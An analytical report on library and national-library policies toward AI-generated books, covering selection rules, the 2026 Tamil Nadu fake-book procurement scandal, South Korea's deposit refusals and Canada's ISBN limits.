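The table shows how each rule, as worded, would apply to three books: an AI-written cookbook whose recipes work, a human-written novel with an AI-generated cover, and a history that a scholar wrote in Polish and a model translated into English.

| Rule | AI-written cookbook | Human novel, AI cover | Machine-translated history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper-Dubois | Refuse, even as a gift | Consider as usual | Unclear |
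| MORE | Avoid; may keep with a note if already bought | Avoid, read literally | Probably avoid |
| Salt Lake County (proposed) | Possible, but unlikely if good human-written alternatives exist | Consider if the image is good | Consider if a person has verified the translation |
| Richmond Hill | Consider as usual; try to label | Consider as usual; try to label | Consider as usual; try to label |

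The cookbook would fail under all four rules if its recipes didn't work. The rules therefore differ on competent AI-made books, which are likely to become more common as models improve.

The translated history is the hardest case. A human wrote the history, but a machine produced every English sentence in it, so it's unclear whether Jasper-Dubois would consider it "written" by AI. MORE defines AI-assisted work as human work that somebody used AI to edit, refine or error-check. That definition doesn't include translation, so a respected scholar's book could end up in the same category as the cookbook.

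According to American Libraries, a patron of Boise Public Library in Idaho requested *The Funny Bear's Very Scary Journey*, a children's book with a human author and illustrations credited on the cover to Midjourney. Sarah Manning, the librarian who handled the request, worried that Midjourney might have copied another artist's work. She bought the book anyway, partly because a patron had asked for it, though under MORE's standards she should have tried to avoid it.

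### The University of California's unselected e-book

None of these rules would have helped much with the e-book of AI summaries that turned up in the University of California's catalogue, because no librarian had selected it. Chau calls it a "human-mediated repackaging" of AI-summarised content. Librarians across the university's libraries discussed what to do, frustrated that a publisher was repackaging existing material and selling it back to libraries, which then had to use staff time to manage or avoid it.

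They asked the publisher and their book vendor for more notice of machine-generated content and better tools for identifying it. Some of this information had already started to appear. In *Proces or guide for assessing AI-generated content in ebooks?*, posted to a librarians' mailing list in April 2025, Chau (2025) said a colleague had spotted a new mention of AI-generated content in GOBI, a system for ordering academic books. She asked whether others had developed selection criteria or were adding the information to their catalogues. Such a label helps librarians choose individual titles, but it wouldn't by itself stop a book that arrives without being chosen.

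Nobody had the chance to review this e-book. Ordinary criteria would have allowed a selector to decline it just because it repeated existing material.

Chau found that many academic libraries had not yet addressed AI-generated content in their guidelines. But Northern Michigan University's Olson Library has a *collection development policy* under which it generally avoids materials "generated using artificial intelligence", along with self-published books and most textbooks.

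### How many libraries have a rule

Information Today's *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (2026), published in November, compares AI policy documents from 16 public library systems. It finds that most favour "responsible innovation", but they differ widely in how much risk they accept. The sample can illustrate that range, but it is too small to establish how common any particular rule is.

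*Accountability, Integrity*, a separate preprint, also analyses 16 policies, found by searching more than 200 public library websites. All 16 govern internal or staff use of AI, and the most common values in them are privacy and security. More of those libraries may have written rules on AI, because a search for separate AI policies could easily miss rules in other documents. Salt Lake County and Jasper-Dubois, for example, put their rules on AI-made books in their collection policies.

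In a spring 2026 survey of 327 public library workers, 9% said their library had an AI policy of any kind, 21% said it was writing one, 53% said it had none, and the rest didn't know (Park et al., 2026, *AI Policy for Public Libraries*). These are shares of workers, not libraries, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

In a survey by Library Futures, the 29 respondents with an AI policy mostly found it of little use, though slightly useful for understanding what staff were allowed to do with AI. Respondents who wanted a policy gave reasons such as guiding collection development and labelling or removing AI-generated content in subscription services. Library Futures is drafting a model policy that will cover collections.

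The American Library Association's AI guidance leaves the choice to each library. According to American Libraries' *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026), thirty people wrote it, some strongly for AI and some strongly against. Chip McAuley, who co-chaired the group, described the document as "Here's what to consider" rather than as instructions.

### Applying a rule without knowing how a book was made

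Nick Tanzi, assistant director of a public library in New York State, told American Libraries that the worst policy is one that a library can't enforce or enforces very unevenly. When AI-generated books get past a library's policy, he thinks it is because publishers and vendors didn't disclose the use of AI.

A ban also rewards authors who conceal their use of AI. Salt Lake County's approach is better in this respect because disclosure makes a purchase more likely.

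But Salt Lake County can't avoid the problem entirely, because its selectors can scrutinize a book more closely only if something makes them suspicious. During the webinar, one participant asked twice in the chat how this scrutiny would work in practice, and another asked how anyone could evaluate a book without buying a copy (WebJunction, 2026, transcript). Kara Huggard, one of the presenters, agreed that it isn't always possible and suggested Amazon previews and reviews with photographs. When a third participant complained about the time this took, Huggard replied that selectors don't need to do as much research for a well-known publisher or author.

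That is a sensible way to save time, but it puts nearly all the scrutiny on unknown and self-published authors, including those who have never used AI. The University of California also found that a well-known publisher is no guarantee.

Some warning signs are also becoming less useful. A participant pointed out that image generators had become much better at drawing hands within the past year. Vendors don't always screen for AI-generated books, either. Katie Wegner, another presenter, knew of no AI filter at Ingram, a major book wholesaler, and said that Brodart, her library's main print supplier, relies on publishers to disclose AI use.

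A defender of bans could reply that a ban can be worthwhile even if some books evade it. A library can still refuse the AI-generated books it recognises, which is all a "reasonable effort" standard requires. The American Library Association likewise asks libraries to address AI materials that are "known or reasonably identifiable". A ban also gives staff a quick answer to unwanted offers. One participant in the webinar chat regularly received purchase requests for low-quality AI books, apparently from the people who had produced them, and another had seen the same thing.

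Richmond Hill's selectors can decide whether to buy a book without knowing how it was made, but they need to know this before they can label it.

### Whether ordinary quality criteria are enough

Many bad AI-generated books fail ordinary selection criteria. A selector who looked inside the Chinese New Year book, or the one about rabbits that make their own clothes, could reject it without asking who wrote it.

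But selectors seldom see that much of a book. One webinar participant said that very poor AI-generated books can suddenly fill a gap in a subject such as barndominiums, homes built in the style of barns. The participant's library had bought one of these books. Salt Lake County is willing to consider AI-generated books that fill gaps, so it could buy similarly poor ones. Huggard said that if such books fell short of the criteria, the library would wait for one from a mainstream publisher. Her library had not yet had a case where an AI-generated book was the only option.

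Selectors also can't test most of what a book claims, such as whether every recipe in a cookbook works. They rely on the author's competence, the publisher's editing and other people's reviews. A chatbot-written book under an invented name may have none of these, so how a book was made is evidence of its quality. This matters most when mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot. A home-canning recipe with too short a processing time reads just like a safe one but can cause botulism.

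For books on health, food and safety, a better rule might be to require an identifiable author or editor who is qualified to vouch for the contents. Selectors could apply this rule without knowing whether AI was involved, and it would also exclude dangerous books by unqualified people. However, it would take time to apply and would exclude some good self-published books by people without credentials.

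However, quality criteria don't address the objection that AI companies have used authors' work without paying for it. Manning leans towards keeping AI-generated books out of libraries because she considers the text a form of plagiarism. That objection also seems to apply to the AI-assisted books that MORE allows, since a chatbot used to edit a novel may have been trained on the same pirated copies as one used to write a novel.

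The distinction between AI-edited and AI-written books makes more sense if the aim is to protect authors' income. A library that buys an AI-edited novel still pays a novelist, while the money it spends on an AI-written novel might otherwise have gone to one. But this reasoning would also favour machine translation when nobody would have paid a human translator, because the original author gains readers and no translator loses work.

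### Intellectual freedom, removal and labels

The Library Bill of Rights opposes excluding works because of their contributors' origin, background or views, but whether this protects machine-written books is debatable. Supporters of exclusion can point out that libraries already decline most books, and that Olson Library's policy rules out whole categories for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions.

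The best argument for accepting AI-narrated and AI-translated books is that they can serve readers with few alternatives. Jacobs and colleagues note that AI narration lets publishers release audiobooks they would not otherwise make, which helps people who can read only by listening. AI translation could do the same for people who read languages with few translated books. A library that refuses both protects performers and translators but leaves these readers with fewer books.

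Waterloo Public Library makes "reasonable efforts" not to buy AI-generated content, but it withdraws a book bought by mistake only if the book meets its normal criteria for removal. This is a useful safeguard because someone who objects to a book's subject could allege that it is AI-generated to try to have it removed. Under Waterloo's rule, such a complaint would lead at most to a label.

A wrong label can still do harm. If nobody had looked into staff suspicions about *A Day at the Beach*, a real author's book could have carried a note of suspected AI content. IFLS investigates before adding such a note, but its staff rely on the same sort of clues. Repeating a book's own disclosure is safer. Salt Lake County does this for *Urlan, Cosmic Cat*, a graphic novel that includes an explanation of how its creator used AI for the pictures. The catalogue record names ChatGPT and the image generator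 DALL-E 3, lists OpenAI as a contributor and gives the genre as "AI art", so patrons can find the book by searching for any of these.

Salt Lake County decided against putting stickers on AI-generated books. A webinar participant whose library prohibits unnecessary labels said such stickers could lead to warnings about content that some people dislike. But a note in the catalogue is much less visible than a sticker, and another participant asked how many patrons would read it. Wegner replied that this was why staff training was especially important.

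## The Tamil Nadu library books affair of 2026

Written selection rules depend on the people applying them wanting good books. Anti-corruption police in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu suspect that some library officials colluded with a supplier. In November 2026 they opened a criminal case over books with false authors and invented facts, alleging that a publisher had compiled the books using ChatGPT and other online sources. The books were printed, but they passed checks on ISBN, publisher and author that libraries also rely on when they buy e-books.

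Tamil Nadu's libraries bought copies outright, so a publisher could make money from a book that nobody opened, and more money by offering more titles. On Hoopla, a junk title earns nothing until somebody borrows it.

### From a complaint to an arrest

Tamil Nadu's chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, opened Periyar Arivulagam, a £26 million library in Coimbatore, on 16 October 2026. Perumal Murugan, an award-winning Tamil writer, was one of the experts the government had appointed to recommend books for it. On the fourth floor he found two racks holding about 1,800 Tamil books from the publisher Agal Vilakku, according to *AI books in library spark ‘literary scam’ row in TN* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *The ‘AI’ library book row scandalising southern India* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) reports that Murugan, writing in the digital magazine Sindhai, described the books as "seemingly AI-generated"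 and full of errors, and said the library had paid far too much for them.

Other people then searched the catalogues of more libraries. Fathima and Raju, in *Libraries of lies*, report hundreds of fake titles across the state, most linked to Agal Vilakku or another unfamiliar publisher, Phoenix 2023. On 9 November the education minister, A. Rajmohan, said the Connemara Library in Chennai had 523 of these titles, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026).

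The matter reached the Madras High Court through a petition accusing officials of disobeying the court's 2024 judgment on library purchasing. On 10 November two judges told the state's anti-corruption agency to register a First Information Report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal case in India. They also ordered the removal of the books, a freeze on the publisher's bank accounts and disciplinary action against the officials responsible. The state's prosecutor had wanted the agency to finish its enquiry first. Thyagarajan reports in *Madras High Court orders FIR over fake, AI-generated books in public libraries* that the judges asked the prosecutor whether he disputed that somebody had committed a crime, and he said he didn't.

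By 14 November the state was preparing to remove more than 70,000 books by two publishers from its libraries, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 70,000 books from two publishers to be removed* (2026). The next day the government suspended five officials. Four were senior librarians at the big state libraries in Chennai and Madurai, one of whom was also in charge of Periyar Arivulagam, and the fifth was the library directorate's chief accounts officer. Two of the five had been on the committee that negotiated prices with publishers. The suspensions followed an internal inquiry, but the department has not published the findings, according to The News Minute's *TN govt suspends five library officials over AI book scam*.

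The agency registered its FIR the same day, naming R. Mohan, the proprietor of Agal Vilakku and Phoenix, and unidentified library officials. Police arrested Mohan on 16 November. A week later, according to Daily Thanthi, they said the irregularities went back three years and involved two more publishers. The newspaper also reported that by 26 November Mohan was in police custody for three days of questioning. No court has convicted him or the officials.

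It is still unclear how much the state spent. Rajmohan said purchases of Tamil books from obscure and allegedly non-existent publishers came to about Rs 1.74 crore (17.4 million rupees) over three years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Content Scam* (2026), which also reports that the government plans to display the seized books. Entangled Text's *Tamil Nadu pulls 70,674 suspect library books and suspends five officials* (2026), on a writing-software company's news page, values the removed books at about Rs 7 crore. Divided by 70,674 books, these totals give average prices of about Rs 246 and Rs 990. The totals may cover different purchases, but the difference matters because Murugan's complaint was partly about inflated prices.

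### How people traced the deception

Murugan noticed the problem while reading the books. A 350-page book credited to Surya Balu presented Naladiyar as a Tamil poet, but the *Naladiyar* is a classical collection of verses attributed to Jain monks. Another book named "Muthuvelu Subbaiah Iyer", who never existed, as Tamil Nadu's first chief minister in 1947. A third showed a sculpture of Nandi, the bull associated with the god Shiva, and wrongly described it as a find from the archaeological site at Keezhadi.

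Catching these mistakes required a reader who knew the subject. The later checks required much less expertise, and officials could have made them before buying anything.

In their article, Fathima and Raju compared catalogue entries with ISBN records and found that some of the numbers belonged to different books and others didn't exist. One mismatch could be a cataloguer's typing error, although the check digit should catch most of those. Repeated mismatches among the same publishers' books are harder to excuse as typing errors.

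However, looking up ISBNs would have caught only some of the books, because the two publishers had also registered thousands of ISBNs of their own. Chithra reports in *Chennai Publisher Accused Of Using ChatGPT To Create Books* that the FIR gives figures of 2,393 books for Agal Vilakku between December 2024 and February 2026, and 2,923 for Phoenix. A buyer who looked up one of those numbers would have learned only that the book was properly registered.

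The registrations were much more revealing when viewed together. Agal Vilakku's 2,393 books had 418 named authors, but six of those names accounted for 745 books on unrelated subjects. The name "Monika Ravi" was on 162 books, or about 11 a month. Anyone with the publisher's list in a spreadsheet could have found this in a few minutes by sorting by author.

Some of the books were credited to real people. The Kalaignar Centenary Library in Madurai had a book called *Democracy and People's Right in the Contemporary World* under the name of the economist Jean Drèze, who said he had never written it. Fathima and Raju also mention a book on reproductive rights credited to a British actor and one on politics credited to an American novelist. Asking the supposed author is close to conclusive, but it works only when the author is real and answers. It can't settle who wrote the 162 books credited to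 Monika Ravi if she is an invention.

Murugan looked for the publisher Agal Vilakku in Madipakkam, the part of Chennai where it was supposed to be, and didn't find it. The News Minute's reporters couldn't trace either of the two publishers. But according to the FIR, Mohan ran both from a single address in Madipakkam, where printing businesses also operated. If so, the publishers did exist, and the overlap between them was a better warning sign than the failure to find them. The enquiry found that they had 74 authors in common and that both had listed several of the same titles as their own.

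### One title, two more authors

Nina Schick wrote *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. According to the FIR, Agal Vilakku listed the same title under the name Manisha Saravanan, and Phoenix listed it under Charulatha Vivek.

A librarian who was offered Agal Vilakku's version might check the ISBN first, and the book would pass if the number matched the publisher's registration. If the librarian then looked up the publisher, they would find a firm with a proprietor and an address. That would probably be enough for a busy librarian who didn't know that Phoenix was at the same address.

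The problem with the book is the author's name. A search for the title would bring up Schick. Even a selector who had never heard of her could see from their lists that the two publishers credited different people with the same book.

This is strong evidence of false attribution, but it doesn't show what the pages contain. They could hold Schick's own text, a translation of it, or something a chatbot wrote to fit her title. Somebody would have to compare the books to find out. The answer hardly matters for selection, since a library should turn down all three.

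### Where selection broke down

In *Ramasubbu vs K.Gopal, Ias, on 16 November, 2026*, Justice G. R. Swaminathan (2026) lists nine questions that the High Court put to the state that day. They are not findings, but they show where the judges think the process may have failed.

The state divides its purchasing into "general" and "special", and the books for Periyar Arivulagam came under the special category. The judges asked whether the same conditions applied to both. If not, officials may have been able to stock a new library without the usual safeguards.

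The judges also asked how many books a 137-member expert committee had recommended, how long it had, and how many of its recommendations the state ignored. They also asked how many books the experts had rejected and how many of those the library bought anyway. The workload alone could have been a problem. Agal Vilakku offered more than 2,300 titles, about 17 per expert if divided equally, and the committee also had books from other publishers to consider. Entangled Text cites a report in the newspaper DT Next that the whole purchase took about 30 days.

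The state had already told the court that it bought about 1,700 of those titles, slightly fewer than the number of Agal Vilakku books Murugan counted in the library. Since the publisher had registered only 2,393 books, it seems to have offered nearly all of them and sold almost three-quarters. The judges asked who had rejected the other 600, at what stage and why, and what had made the 1,700 acceptable. If reviewers rejected the 600 for made-up facts, it's hard to see why they trusted the rest. If they were only cutting the order to fit a budget, they may never have opened any of the books.

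Another possibility is that the experts never saw the titles. According to Chithra's *Madras High Court Seeks Publisher-Wise Audit*, the court considered at a hearing on 11 November whether someone had digitally inserted a publisher into the lists without the committees' knowledge. The FIR says that Agal Vilakku registered ISBNs for 46 books on 4 February 2026 and another 48 on 5 February, the day the list of selected books went to a high-level committee for approval. If any of those books were on the list, either the experts recommended them before they had ISBNs or somebody added them later. Later insertion remains a suspicion, because a publisher can get an ISBN for a book after reviewers have seen it in draft.

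Kumudam's *4 குழுக்கள் தாண்டியும் நடந்த ஊழல்* (2026) reports that the book purchases got past four committees. Adding a fifth committee would help only if the first four were overworked. If somebody altered the list after the experts finished reviewing it, the state instead needs a record of every change.

### Did AI write the books?

The FIR alleges that Mohan created books from material on websites and from applications including ChatGPT. This allegation deserves more weight than a reader's impression because investigators have examined the books and the publisher's ISBN registrations, but nobody has tested it at a trial. Murugan inferred his view from the mistakes, which he said "suggest that they may have been AI-generated".

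The mistakes look like a chatbot's. Language models often confidently describe people who never existed, and the invented chief minister fits this pattern. A careless human compiler could easily mislabel a photograph, but would have less reason to make up a head of government whose real name is easy to look up. Agal Vilakku also registered about 160 books a month, which points towards AI.

Publishers in Tamil Nadu were selling libraries fake books long before ChatGPT. *Ramasubbu vs K.Gopal, Ias, on 10 November, 2026* (Swaminathan, 2026) quotes at length from the court's 2024 judgment on a 2019 petition. The petitioner had found publishers reprinting old books under new titles and false authors' names and selling them to the state as recent work. One book from 2013 was a copy of *Sivakamiyin Sabatham*, a historical novel by Kalki. The publishers chose books whose copyright had expired or which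 the government had bought for the public, so no heirs could sue. The judgment also cites a 1985 short story in which a publisher describes tearing the covers off unsold stock and selling it to libraries again under a new title.

A publisher can produce 160 titles a month this way without any AI, and *Deepfakes* may have been made the same way. The catalogue is therefore probably a mixture of AI-generated and other books. AI seems the most likely source of the books with invented people in them, but it would be a mistake to describe all 70,000 copies as AI-generated, as some headlines have done. Drafts or chat histories from the publisher's computers would be much better evidence of AI use than the books' prose.

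The court has treated the distinction as unimportant for purchasing. According to Chithra's *Tamil Nadu Library Book Procurement Scam*, it said that public libraries shouldn't buy AI-generated, plagiarised or misleading books. Taken literally, that would ban even accurate, openly labelled AI-generated books, a rule as strict as Jasper-Dubois's in Indiana. But the judges were responding to a fraud and may not have meant to decide whether libraries could buy such books.

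### What the two parties say

Vijay's party, the TVK, defeated the DMK and came to power in 2026. He blames the previous government, calling the DMK a "crowd of corruption". Rajmohan says that people used AI to produce fake books for years under DMK rule.

The DMK replies that the books carried purchase stamps from June, which would mean they were bought under Vijay, and asks who authorised the purchase. According to Dinamani (2026), another Tamil newspaper, former DMK minister Govi. Chezhian also pointed out that Murugan had himself been on the committee recommending books. Both sides have filed complaints with the anti-corruption agency.

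Chezhian's point about Murugan is weak. Murugan's job was to recommend modern literature and criticism, and nothing suggests that he recommended these books or saw the final list. The stamps are a better argument, although a library may stamp a book when it arrives, months after the order. The list went up for approval in February, when the DMK was still in office, and police say the irregularities began about three years ago. Those dates would place most of the responsibility on officials who served under the DMK. But the new government opened the library with the books on the shelves and, if the stamps are genuine, also took delivery of them.

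Swaminathan saw a pattern across governments, writing that "actors change, actions do not". The 2019 petition was filed when a third party, the AIADMK, was in power, and the court decided it under the DMK.

### Reforms before the court

The 2024 judgment had already called for transparent purchasing, but in Swaminathan's words the earlier guidelines "have been rendered toothless". On 16 November the court therefore attached three sets of proposals to its order. One came from Badri Seshadri of the publisher Kizhakku Pathippagam, and the other two from people in the trade who didn't want to be named. The judges called the suggestions fairly comprehensive and asked the government to respond by the next hearing. They want it to issue a binding procedure as a formal government order, and will then close the contempt case.

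On 11 November, the judges had suggested that the library department publish a list of everything it had bought over the past twenty years, with the quantities, the payments to each supplier, and the dates on which publishers submitted their bills and were paid. These dates could show whether officials had paid favoured suppliers faster. The court did not order this, but warned that the public would draw its own conclusions if the department refused.

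A program could cheaply do most of the extra checks on ISBNs and authors. It could look up each ISBN, search for the title under other authors, and flag any name with dozens of new books. A person would still have to review the results, because small publishers often work from home and some real authors are extremely prolific. But if officials were colluding with the supplier, as the police suspect, they could have ignored the warnings.

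Publishing the list is harder to get around because outsiders can check it. Tamil publishers know their competitors and would surely have noticed an unknown firm selling 1,700 titles to one library. But this would save money only if the state published the list before paying. A record of the past twenty years would mainly help investigators.

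## National libraries: deposit in South Korea and ISBNs in Canada

South Korea's national library has had less choice over what it buys than Tamil Nadu, where committees had to approve a book before the state bought it. Publishers must send the library their new books, and if a book is for sale, the library must pay for one copy. A company that can produce books for almost nothing can therefore earn money from titles that no reader wants. In May 2026 South Korea's parliament gave the library the power to refuse some of these books. Canada's national library has intervened earlier, by limiting the ISBNs it issues for books made mainly with AI.

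### What South Korea pays for a deposited book

Anyone who publishes a book in South Korea must deposit it with the National Library of Korea within 30 days, according to the library's *Legal Deposit*. Publishers normally submit two copies, which the library keeps permanently. The requirement also covers e-books that have an ISBN, and a publisher who does not comply can be fined up to 3 million won (about $2,000).

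The library pays the market price of the copy that readers will use. Under its 2022 guidelines for online materials, this is normally the list price that the publisher sets in the e-book file. The library's instructions for depositing e-books show that the list price is already entered as the amount claimed when a publisher asks for compensation. If a publisher deposits the same e-book in two file formats, the library pays for only one, and it can ask for evidence of sales when a price looks unusually high.

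When the library began taking e-books in 2016, it paid 12.1 million won in five months, according to The Korea Times' *1 year, 1 publisher, 9,000 books*. In 2024 it paid 262.7 million won (about $190,000), roughly nine times as much per month. Some of that growth would have happened without any abuse, because the scheme was new in 2016 and took time to catch on. The figures also don't cover 2025, the year the controversy is about.

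### Luminary Books and the money at stake

Luminary Books, a Seoul company founded by engineers in 2022, released about 9,000 titles in 2025, or 25 a day, on subjects from economics to food. Koreans call this "one-click" publishing. Luminary may not be the most prolific such publisher, since the news site Bizhankook reports that an unnamed publisher put out 17,000 books that year, most of them made with generative AI.

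Critics accused Luminary of using deposit as a source of income. The company denied online claims that it had profited from the system. It also defended AI as a useful tool for improving productivity and quality, and said that several bestsellers from established publishers appeared to contain largely AI-generated text.

A publisher that deposits 9,000 e-books with a list price of 10,000 won (about $7) each can claim 90 million won (about $65,000), a third of what the library paid for all e-books in 2024. Printed editions could bring in further payments, and publishers must also deposit their books with a second library, the National Assembly Library. These sums could be nearly all profit for a company that generates most of its text, but they would be small for a conventional publisher that had to pay authors and editors for 9,000 books.

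However, this is only what a publisher could claim, not what Luminary received. The law required Luminary to send in the books, so doing so isn't evidence of bad faith. Asking for the money was optional, so the library's payment records would show whether the critics are right.

### Why the library refused 395 e-books

The library rejected 395 of the e-books that Luminary submitted in the third quarter of 2025, on the grounds that they were too short, repeated themselves or merely collected material that was already public. At 10,000 won each, they would have cost the library just under 4 million won, or less than $3,000.

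Library Learning Space (2026), a news site for librarians, reported that the decision the library announced on 4 February was its first refusal of AI publications, and that it previously had to buy such books at the regular price. This is a little misleading, because the library's guidelines of July 2022, which predate ChatGPT, already excluded all three kinds of material. They rule out e-books with fewer than 50 pages of text, books padded with repeated passages, and compilations of material such as proverbs, laws and out-of-copyright literature, so the library didn't need to show that a machine had written them.

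These rules work well against careless mass production, but much less well against a 200-page AI-generated book that doesn't repeat itself or copy any one source, and such books have become easy to make. Quality can also be poor in ways that the guidelines don't mention. The Korea Times shows a page from an AI-translated Korean edition of the *Odyssey* that contains "alppano", internet slang for "it's not my business". A long translation with a few lines like that could meet every formal requirement.

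The library's right to refuse books was already a legal question before generative AI. Kim and Oh, in *A Study on Improving Methods of Legal Deposit and Compensation of Books*, reviewed Korean court cases on refused deposits and fair payment, and recommended more specific legislation on compensation. A publisher is more likely to succeed in challenging a library's guidelines than in challenging a power explicitly granted by statute.

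### Low preservation value, not AI generation

South Korea's National Assembly passed a law on 7 May 2026 that combined bills from members of both main parties. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed*, the national library's director may now refuse materials with low preservation value, or ask for fewer copies, after a review by the Library Materials Review Committee. The state can also reclaim compensation that a publisher obtained improperly.

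News reports differ on what the committee has to decide. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that the director may decline "AI-generated publications" after the review, which would be a different rule from one based on preservation value. For example, a rule against AI generation would exclude an AI-generated novel that starts a national argument about machine authorship but admit a thin collection of proverbs that a person copied out by hand, while a rule based on preservation value should do the opposite.

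The Asia Business Daily's version is almost certainly correct. It is more detailed and includes the power to reduce the number of copies, which would make little sense if the library were supposed to keep these books out. The newspaper also explains that the library can't exclude a book solely because somebody used AI, and that some in the publishing industry want the public to understand that the amendment isn't a ban. One-click publishing prompted the law, which is probably why a short summary presented it as the test.

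AI could still matter indirectly. The library has yet to set detailed criteria, and The Asia Business Daily expects them to cover how far human authors planned, edited and checked a book, as well as the value of its information. If the committee weighs human involvement heavily, the practical difference between the two rules will shrink.

The committee will also need a way to handle the volume. Luminary published about 36 titles per working day in 2025, so members can't read them all. In February the library said it would inspect deposits more thoroughly when a publisher receives more ISBNs than average. This is a sensible place to start because it doesn't depend on detecting AI, and the number of titles was also one of the clearest warning signs in Tamil Nadu. But big, respectable publishers also need a lot of ISBNs, so a high count should lead only to a closer look.

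Reclaiming money will be easy where a publisher claimed twice for one text under two titles, because the payment was plainly improper. A publisher that deposited a dull but genuine e-book at its retail price did what the law then required, so that money will be hard to reclaim.

The revised Library Act was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Webtoons and Web Novels to Be Preserved by the State*. That article covers another change, a duty to deposit online comics and serial novels. If the refusal power came into force on the same day, it is too new to judge its effects. The annual compensation total and the number of refusals would be the obvious measures of those effects, but they would not cover other Korean libraries, where Bizhankook found at least 150 one-click books in public collections.

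### Paying only for books that sell

Parliament could have dealt with the incentive more directly by changing when the library pays. The library already applies a suitable test to unusually expensive e-books. It accepts the publisher's price as the market price if the publisher shows at least 20 sales through three shops or distributors within a year of publication, not counting repeat purchases from the same account.

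Extending this test to all e-books would make it pointless to publish books with one click just to collect compensation. If a publisher bought 20 copies of its own book to pass the test, at 10,000 won each, it would lose 60,000 won in commission to collect a payment of 10,000 won, assuming that shops keep 30% of the price. The library would not need to judge the book's quality or authorship.

The drawback is that some good specialist books sell fewer than 20 copies in their first year, and their publishers may need the compensation most. Kim Tae-gyun, who owns the scientific publisher Cocoon Books, told The Korea Times that losing the compensation system entirely could damage the industry's finances. An exemption for publishers that release only a few titles a year would protect most of these books, although a mass producer could try to split its list among several small companies.

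### Canada's declaration of human authorship

Library and Archives Canada issues free ISBNs to Canadian publishers, except those that publish only in French, which apply to Quebec's national library. Someone who generates hundreds of books can therefore request hundreds of ISBNs at no cost. By June 2026 the agency was warning on its page *Apply for an ISBN account* that requests might take up to two months, because it had received a large number that needed extra processing. It didn't attribute the backlog to AI.

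Canada's ISBN agency requires publishers to declare that a human wrote the publication, under guidance dated 9 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Limits ISBN Allocations for Books Made Mainly With AI* (2026). Authors may use AI to generate ideas and for routine tasks such as grammar review and formatting. The agency limits ISBNs for works whose text, illustrations or translations are primarily AI-generated. It hasn't published a numerical quota, and it describes the guidance as under review.

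Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* (2026) describes the change as an update to limit AI-created books, which is less than a ban. But it is hard to see how an openly AI-written novel could get even one ISBN if its publisher must first declare that a person wrote it. The limit makes more sense for a picture book with a human author and Midjourney illustrations, since its publisher could truthfully make the declaration and still face a limit because of the pictures. The same goes for a scholar's book that a model translated into English.

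The agency has no separate procedure for checking whether a book is AI-generated. Avis (2026) reports in *Receipts, Please* that the Canadian Authors Association, which lobbied for the rule, is waiting to hear how the declarations will be monitored. Publishers themselves may not know whether a book is AI-generated. McGrath (2026) reports in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* that Alana Wilcox, the editorial director of Coach House Books in Toronto, asks writers to be open about AI-generated material and considers existing detection tools unreliable. An honest publisher could therefore sign a false declaration because an author had misled it.

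The agency's general terms may be more useful than the declaration. According to Library and Archives Canada's *About ISBNs* (2025), revised the same day in October, the agency can ask for proof of identity, require a justification for large or repeated requests, audit how publishers use their numbers, and suspend accounts. It also forbids publishers to open several profiles or use third parties to get round its limits. Staff could use these powers to question someone who wanted 160 ISBNs a month, roughly the number one Tamil Nadu publisher was registering, without having to prove anything about AI. The powers would be of little use against a person who publishes four AI-generated health guides a year.

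### What a book loses without an ISBN

Copibec's *How to get an ISBN* explains that an ISBN helps booksellers, librarians and readers find a book. Wholesalers and library vendors load publishers' metadata feeds into their ordering systems, so a book without an ISBN is usually missing from the lists that library selectors and shop buyers search. If a customer asks for it, the shop may have to contact the author.

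Without an ISBN, the author can still sell copies from a website or offer one to the local library. Amazon also sells Kindle e-books without ISBNs and gives authors a free ISBN for other editions, although they can't use that number to distribute the book through other companies, according to *Everything Self-Publishing Authors Need to Know about ISBN*. So refusing an ISBN would do more to keep a book out of libraries and independent shops than to keep it off the market. This benefits libraries, because most of the growth in AI-generated books seems to have been on Amazon, and a limit on ISBNs could help keep it there.

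But like a ban in a library's selection policy, the limit favours people who conceal their use of AI. A first-time author who admits that the illustrations are AI-generated could lose access to bookshops, while someone who lies about a book written entirely by ChatGPT gets an ISBN and looks more respectable. If readers start to believe that a Canadian ISBN means a human author, a false declaration will become more valuable.

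The same system could instead give every eligible book an ISBN and record what the publisher declared about AI, which libraries could then use in their own selection policies. There would be less reason to lie, since an author who answered honestly would still get the ISBN. However, this would not reduce the number of AI-generated books in the supply chain, and the authors' association considers even the present limit "only a first step", according to EconoTimes.

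Library and Archives Canada treats deposit as a separate duty under its own Act, so refusing a book an ISBN also doesn't settle whether the national collection should include it. But the library would find it harder to notice a book without an ISBN.

### Should a national library keep machine-made books?

Other deposit libraries face similar problems. Japan also compensates publishers. The National Diet Library's *第 39 回納本制度審議会 会次第* (2025), the agenda for a meeting of its advisory council on deposit, lists reports on the compensation budget and on collecting online materials, but no item on AI-generated books. The National Library of Poland's *National Library Directors Discuss AI and the Future of Libraries in Busan* (2026) reports that AI was the main subject when the Korean library hosted the directors of national libraries from more than 40 countries in Busan in August 2026.

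An archivist could object to refusing such books because deposit libraries are meant to keep bad works as well as good ones. Librarians have often been poor judges of what later readers would want, and cheap fiction, advertising and propaganda have all become useful to historians. A historian of the 2020s will surely want to know what one-click publishing looked like, and the *Odyssey* with internet slang in it is excellent evidence of that, even though it is a bad translation. Deposit copies may also have a practical use. If a book with an invented author gives dangerous medical advice and its seller then withdraws it, the deposit copy may be the only way to find out what readers were told.

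Those who would refuse the books point to the cost, and The Asia Business Daily reports concern that the books would use up the library's space and budget. The argument about space is weak for e-books. If each file is 5 megabytes, 9,000 of them total 45 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even with backups in several places, this is little for a library that planned to add about 400,000 digital items in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Library of Korea Releases Text Data for "Homegrown AI" Training*.

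In print, two copies each of 9,000 titles, at 1.5 centimetres per book, would fill 270 metres of shelving every year. Those 18,000 books from one publisher would also make up more than 5% of the 330,000 printed volumes that the library planned to add in 2026.

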